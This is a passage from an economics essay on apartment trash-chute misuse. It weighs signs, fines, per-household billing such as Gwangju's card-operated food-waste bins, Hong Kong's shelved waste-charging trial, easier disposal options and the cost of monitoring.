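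| The room is clean and residents are unsure whether the board enforces the rule | Helps for a while, until they learn that it doesn't | Moderate |
| Most residents voted for the rule | Helps | Moderate, but from groups of three |
| Residents care only about money and effort, and know that nobody collects fines | Nothing | Follows from the model |
| Bags and boxes already cover the floor | May backfire | Suggestive |
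| Residents comply as a favour, and the fine looks like a fee | May backfire | Mixed |

Boards keep putting up such signs partly because the signs are cheap. If a sign costs $20 and each misuse wastes $55, preventing one misuse more than covers the cost. The board then has little reason to find out whether the sign works, so a sign that provokes one extra misuse a month could stay up for years.

A board can keep most of a sign's benefits without the risks by leaving out the fine. The sign could explain that folded cartons spring open in the shaft, give the location of the nearest container, and list a phone number for residents who can't carry a box that far. If a large majority voted for the rule, the sign could mention that too. The board should clean the room before putting up the sign. Residents who care only about the $4.40 will ignore it, but they would also have ignored an unenforced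 fine.

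## What changes when misuse or its cost can be traced to a household

A sign does not change a selfish resident's $4.40 gain from misuse. To remove that gain, a building has to change one of the numbers used to calculate it. The board can do this by identifying misusers, charging each household for its own use, making the proper option easier, or dividing the cost among fewer households.

| Change to the running example | Selfish resident's gain from misuse |
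|---|---|
| None | $4.40 |
| Board identifies one misuser in ten and collects the $200 fine | −$15.60 |
| Board identifies one misuser in ten and bills them for the $60 repair, with no fine | −$1.54 |
| Board bills every misuser for the $60 repair | −$55.00 |
| A container on each floor cuts the effort that misuse saves to $0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Ten households share the cost instead of 100 | −$1.00 |

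Billing culprits for the repair works without any fine, as long as the board identifies more than 7.4 per cent of them. At the 30 per cent catch rate that Tan reports for Singapore's pilot programme, even NYCHA's $15 fine would carry an expected penalty of $4.50, which is just enough.

Smaller changes can also help. If a nearer container reduces the value of the effort saved by misuse to $2, the board has to collect the $200 fine for only 0.7 per cent of misuses instead of 2.2 per cent. Dividing the cost among fewer households is harder because the board rarely knows which floor a box came from.

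### Weighing each household's food waste

The best field evidence comes from South Korea, where many apartment blocks switched from splitting a waste bill to charging each household for its own waste. From 2013, each tower's bill in the city of Gwangju was 5.7 cents per kilogram of food waste. Residents shared a bin and split the bill equally, so in a tower of 450 households, about the average size, an extra kilogram cost the household that threw it away roughly a hundredth of a cent.

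The city then began to install bins that open only when a resident taps a card. Each bin weighs the waste and shows the weight and fee, and each household pays for what it throws away. Lee and Seo (2022), in *Group Size, Measurement Precision, and Marginal Abatement Cost Curves*, followed 570 towers with about 255,000 households from 2014 to 2020. About half switched to the new bins, which reduced their food waste by 32 per cent, or 93 kilograms per household per year. The reduction was still 29 per cent after nearly seven years.

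Towers had to apply for the bins, so those that switched may have had residents who were keener to reduce waste. But early and late adopters reduced their waste by similar amounts. A city official also told Lee and Seo that a tower's decision depended heavily on who led the residents' association, so most households had little influence on when their tower switched.

*Exploring Effective Incentive Design to Reduce Food Waste* (2017) reports a similar result from Mapo, a district of Seoul. Twelve apartment complexes switched to card-operated bins in January 2016, while 61 kept splitting the bill. The article's averages imply that waste fell by roughly 36 per cent relative to 12 similar complexes that did not switch. The data cover only seven months after the change, and the 12 complexes that switched were close together, so something local could have contributed. Asia Business Daily's *Bucheon-si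 Reduces Food Waste Disposal by 24% with RFID-Based Volume Measurement System* reports a reduction of about 24.5 per cent, based on one complex in another city.

#### Was it the money?

The rational-choice model predicts the direction of these changes, but the sums were small. A Gwangju household that threw away 93 kilograms less saved about $5.30 a year. When the city raised the fee by 58 per cent in 2020, households with their own bills did not cut their waste any further compared with households that split theirs.

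Lee (2026), in *Does a Food Waste Tax Work?*, found that the wider Korean move from flat fees to charges based on quantity cut food waste by 21 per cent. Households saved $169 a year by buying fewer groceries, but spent 55 more hours a year on preparing meals and related chores, which Lee values at $175. Since the charge itself fell by just $3, a household that cared only about time and money would have done slightly better by not changing its habits.

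Part of the explanation may be that the bins show people how much they waste. In Gwangju, residents used the cards for a few weeks before household billing began. They saw the weight of their waste but still split the bill, so a selfish resident had almost no reason to throw away less. Lee reports that waste nevertheless fell by more than 10 per cent. Novelty may account for some of this, and some residents may have disliked the machine keeping a record. Either way, a card reader on a chute door might reduce misuse before the board fines anybody.

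### Waste that goes elsewhere

Charging households for waste gives them a reason to get rid of it some other way. In 1996, the economists Don Fullerton and Thomas Kinnaman published a study of 75 households in Charlottesville, Virginia, where the city had begun charging 80 cents for each bag of garbage. The volume of garbage fell by 37 per cent but its weight by only 14 per cent, because people packed their bags more tightly. Fullerton and Kinnaman estimated that illegal or suspicious disposal might account for 28 per cent of the reduction in weight. Their sample was small, and they inferred the dumping rather than observing it.

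Lee's estimate for South Korea is lower. The charge reduced food waste by 49 kilograms per household and grocery purchases by 41 kilograms. Dumping can therefore explain at most the remaining 8 kilograms, or 16 per cent of the reduction, and some of that could be food that people ate instead of throwing away. The figure is rough because it is the difference between two estimates from separate data sets.

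The easiest way for Korean households to avoid the food-waste charge is to hide scraps in their ordinary rubbish. That also requires official bags, but the charge is about 40 per cent lower. National statistics suggest that roughly 10 per cent of food waste ends up in ordinary rubbish. Many municipalities respond by opening bags at random and fining offenders up to $100, so the card-operated bins need inspections to back them up.

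*Policy evaluation of waste pricing programs using heterogeneous causal effect estimation* (2020), a study of Italian municipalities that charge by the bag, bin or kilogram, describes illegal dumping as more of a fear than a reality and says that monitoring can reduce it, though its evidence from Italy on both points is anecdotal. Several managers of apartment complexes in Mapo, however, reported more illegal dumping after the card-operated bins arrived, and blamed it on residents finding the new system less convenient.

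A building that locks its chute could have the same problem. If the lock adds $2 worth of trouble to using the chute properly, a resident also saves $2 more by leaving a bag on the floor. Nagarkatti complains that locked chutes cause most of the trash on chute-room floors, which suggests that some residents respond this way.

### Hong Kong's shared refuse rooms

Hong Kong planned to charge for waste by requiring everyone to buy official bags. A bag shows whether somebody has paid but not who left it, which matters in a high-rise where residents drop rubbish down a chute or leave it in a shared room. Wu (2024), in *Hong Kong's 'pay-as-you-throw' waste disposal put on hold*, describes a cleaner who looks after 34 floors, each with its own trash room.

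*Hong Kong shelves twice-delayed waste-charging scheme*, by Cheung and Hung, reports that the government first proposed the scheme in 2004 and the legislature passed it in 2021. Before the planned start in August 2024, officials ran a trial at 14 sites from 1 April to 24 May and gave the bags away free. The Environment and Ecology Bureau's *Report on the Municipal Solid Waste Charging Demonstration Scheme* (2024) gives the results.

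| Type of site | Average use of official bags |
|---|---|
| Public housing and private residential buildings (about 880 households) | About 20% to 56% |
| Residential buildings without management companies (about 50 households) | About 20% |
| Shopping malls | About 70% |
| Restaurants | About 80% to 100% |
| Care homes and government offices | 100% |

Use of the bags in the residential buildings declined as the trial went on. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the manager of Lin Tsui Estate, a public housing block of about 300 households, put use there at only about 20 per cent. But in a survey, 60 per cent of respondents who had collected the bags said they used them always or often, though only about a quarter of residents responded.

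The bags were free during the trial, so it tested whether people would follow a new rule that took little effort, not how they would respond to the charge. Even so, most households in some buildings did not comply. A price would have given them a further reason to use ordinary bags. Compliance was much higher in care homes, restaurants and offices, where managers required staff to use the official bags. Workplaces differ from homes in many ways, but it presumably helped that a manager could tell whose job it was to take out the rubbish.

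Enforcement in the residential buildings would have depended on cleaners and managers, who had good reasons to avoid it. Cleaners could recognise the wrong bag by its colour but had difficulty tracing it to a household. Some lived on the estate or nearby and said they would not report anyone, for fear of conflict with other residents. Managers of private buildings worried that they could lose their contracts if they confronted residents. Public housing managers considered cameras expensive and expected to need 15 to 30 per cent more staff.

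The people running private buildings also expected to pay for dealing with rubbish in the wrong bags. That would have restored the shared bill the scheme was supposed to replace. New York's composting fines have a similar weakness in apartment blocks, where the owner pays them instead of the tenant.

The government shelved the scheme in May 2024, partly over enforcement, but also because residents thought the bags were too expensive and wanted more places to recycle. The suspension lasts until at least June 2027, according to RTHK's *Waste charging 'still in play as backup tool'* (2025). The Standard's *HK may revive waste charging only if other efforts fail* reports that the environment secretary, Tse Chin-wan, called the charge a "last resort".

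Hong Kong and Gwangju both wanted households to pay for their own waste. Gwangju's bins identify the household before they open, whereas in Hong Kong somebody would have had to notice the wrong bag after its owner had left and then find out whose it was. The board has the same task if a chute has no lock or camera.

### Making the proper option easier

Hong Kong turned to making recycling easier. The number of public collection points rose from around 300 to more than 800 in about a year, according to the Environment and Ecology Bureau's *2025 Policy Address* (2025). Waste sent to landfill fell from 11,358 tonnes a day in 2021 to 10,510 in 2024, and by another 5 per cent in the year to the first half of 2025. 陳 reported in *港府多管齊下推動回收成效顯著* (December 2026) that disposal had fallen for four years in a row and that recycling had risen by 30 per cent.

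These figures show that waste can fall without a charge, but not that the collection points caused the drop. The policy paper mentions that restaurants were losing customers to trips outside the city, which would also reduce waste. According to 陳 (2026) in *謝展寰稱加強「綠在區區」推動回收*, Tse thinks the debate over charging helped by making people more aware of why recycling matters.

A building could make proper disposal easier by sending a caretaker to collect boxes from outside each door. Suppose each of the 100 households has one box a month and would pay $5 to avoid carrying it down. If collection costs $4 a box, the service is worth its price even if nobody would have misused the chute. At $10 a box, the service is worthwhile only if at least ten households would otherwise misuse the chute, because most of the money is spent on boxes that residents would have carried down themselves.

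Unlike a fine, this service doesn't require the board to know who did what. It also helps residents who can't carry a large box. The board can also make misuse harder, for example by fitting a chute door too narrow for a carton. But a resident may then leave the carton on the floor, so a narrow door works best alongside collection.

Moving the bin can have the opposite effect. Suppose the board closes the chute and puts a single card-operated bin on the ground floor. Nobody can block the chute any more, but every household has to take all its rubbish downstairs. If each makes eight extra trips a month and values the effort at 50 cents a trip, the change costs residents $400 a month.

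### What tracing costs

A card-operated bin in Gwangju costs $1,818 to install and $10.91 a month to run. It serves 60 to 100 households and lasts about five years, because food waste corrodes it. With 80 households to a bin, Lee and Seo put the total cost at about $49 per household over five years, including the effort of wasting less, and the benefits at $114. Roughly half of the benefits come from cheaper waste treatment and half from lower greenhouse-gas emissions.

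The bins would be worthwhile only if at least 26 households shared each one. Such equipment therefore costs least per household in large buildings, where a shared bill also discourages misuse least.

Some Gwangju towers refused the bins because they did not want to pay the running costs, although these came to only 18 cents a month for each of 60 households. The refusal may not have been short-sighted, because the bins required residents to change their habits, while the city saved on waste treatment and everybody benefited from the lower emissions.

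Tracing also intrudes on residents' privacy. A log of who opened a chute door shows when people are at home, and a camera outside the door may record their visitors. Korean inspectors search illegal bags for personal information that identifies the owner. Boards can limit the intrusion by deleting records after a few days unless the chute has jammed. They will still face disputes over the evidence, because a log may show that six households used the chute before a blockage but not which of them caused it.

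### When tolerating misuse is cheaper

Better monitoring can prevent misuse and still be a waste of money. Suppose the building has ten floors with a chute door on each, and a card lock for one door costs as much as a Gwangju bin. Spread over five years, the locks would cost about $41 a month per door, or $412 a month for all ten.

Suppose also that 96 of the 100 households carry their boxes down anyway and four force them into the chute each month. The four misuses cost the building $240 but save the misusers $20 worth of effort, so the net waste is $220. Even if the locks prevented every misuse, the building would spend $412 a month to save $220, so tolerating the misuse is $192 a month cheaper.

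In general, monitoring is worth its cost M only if

n × (c − b) > M,

where n is the number of misuses it prevents. The locks would pay for themselves if they prevented at least eight misuses a month. The other costs raise that number. If each household would pay $1 a month to avoid having its movements recorded, the locks would have to prevent ten.

Displaced dumping has a smaller effect in this example. Suppose a quarter of the boxes that the locks keep out of the chute end up in the stairwell, where removing each one costs $30. The building then saves $30 instead of $55 on each of these boxes, so the locks have to prevent nine misuses instead of eight.

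Tolerating the four misusers makes sense only if other households don't copy them. Suppose that ten of the others always comply and the remaining 86 match the compliance they see, as in the earlier building of mixed types. Compliance would fall towards 71 per cent, and about 29 misuses a month would waste nearly $1,600. The locks would be well worth $412 if they stopped that decline, so a board should check whether misuse is spreading before deciding to tolerate it.

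The board may also be able to deter misuse without watching every door. One hidden camera, moved at random among the ten floors, would record about one misuse in ten. If the board could identify everyone recorded and collect the $200 fine, the expected penalty would be $20, well above the $4.40 gain. The camera, at $41 a month, and $100 for reviewing the footage would together cost less than the four misuses. But residents would have to accept a hidden camera, and if they could see it, a misuser could use the chute on another floor.
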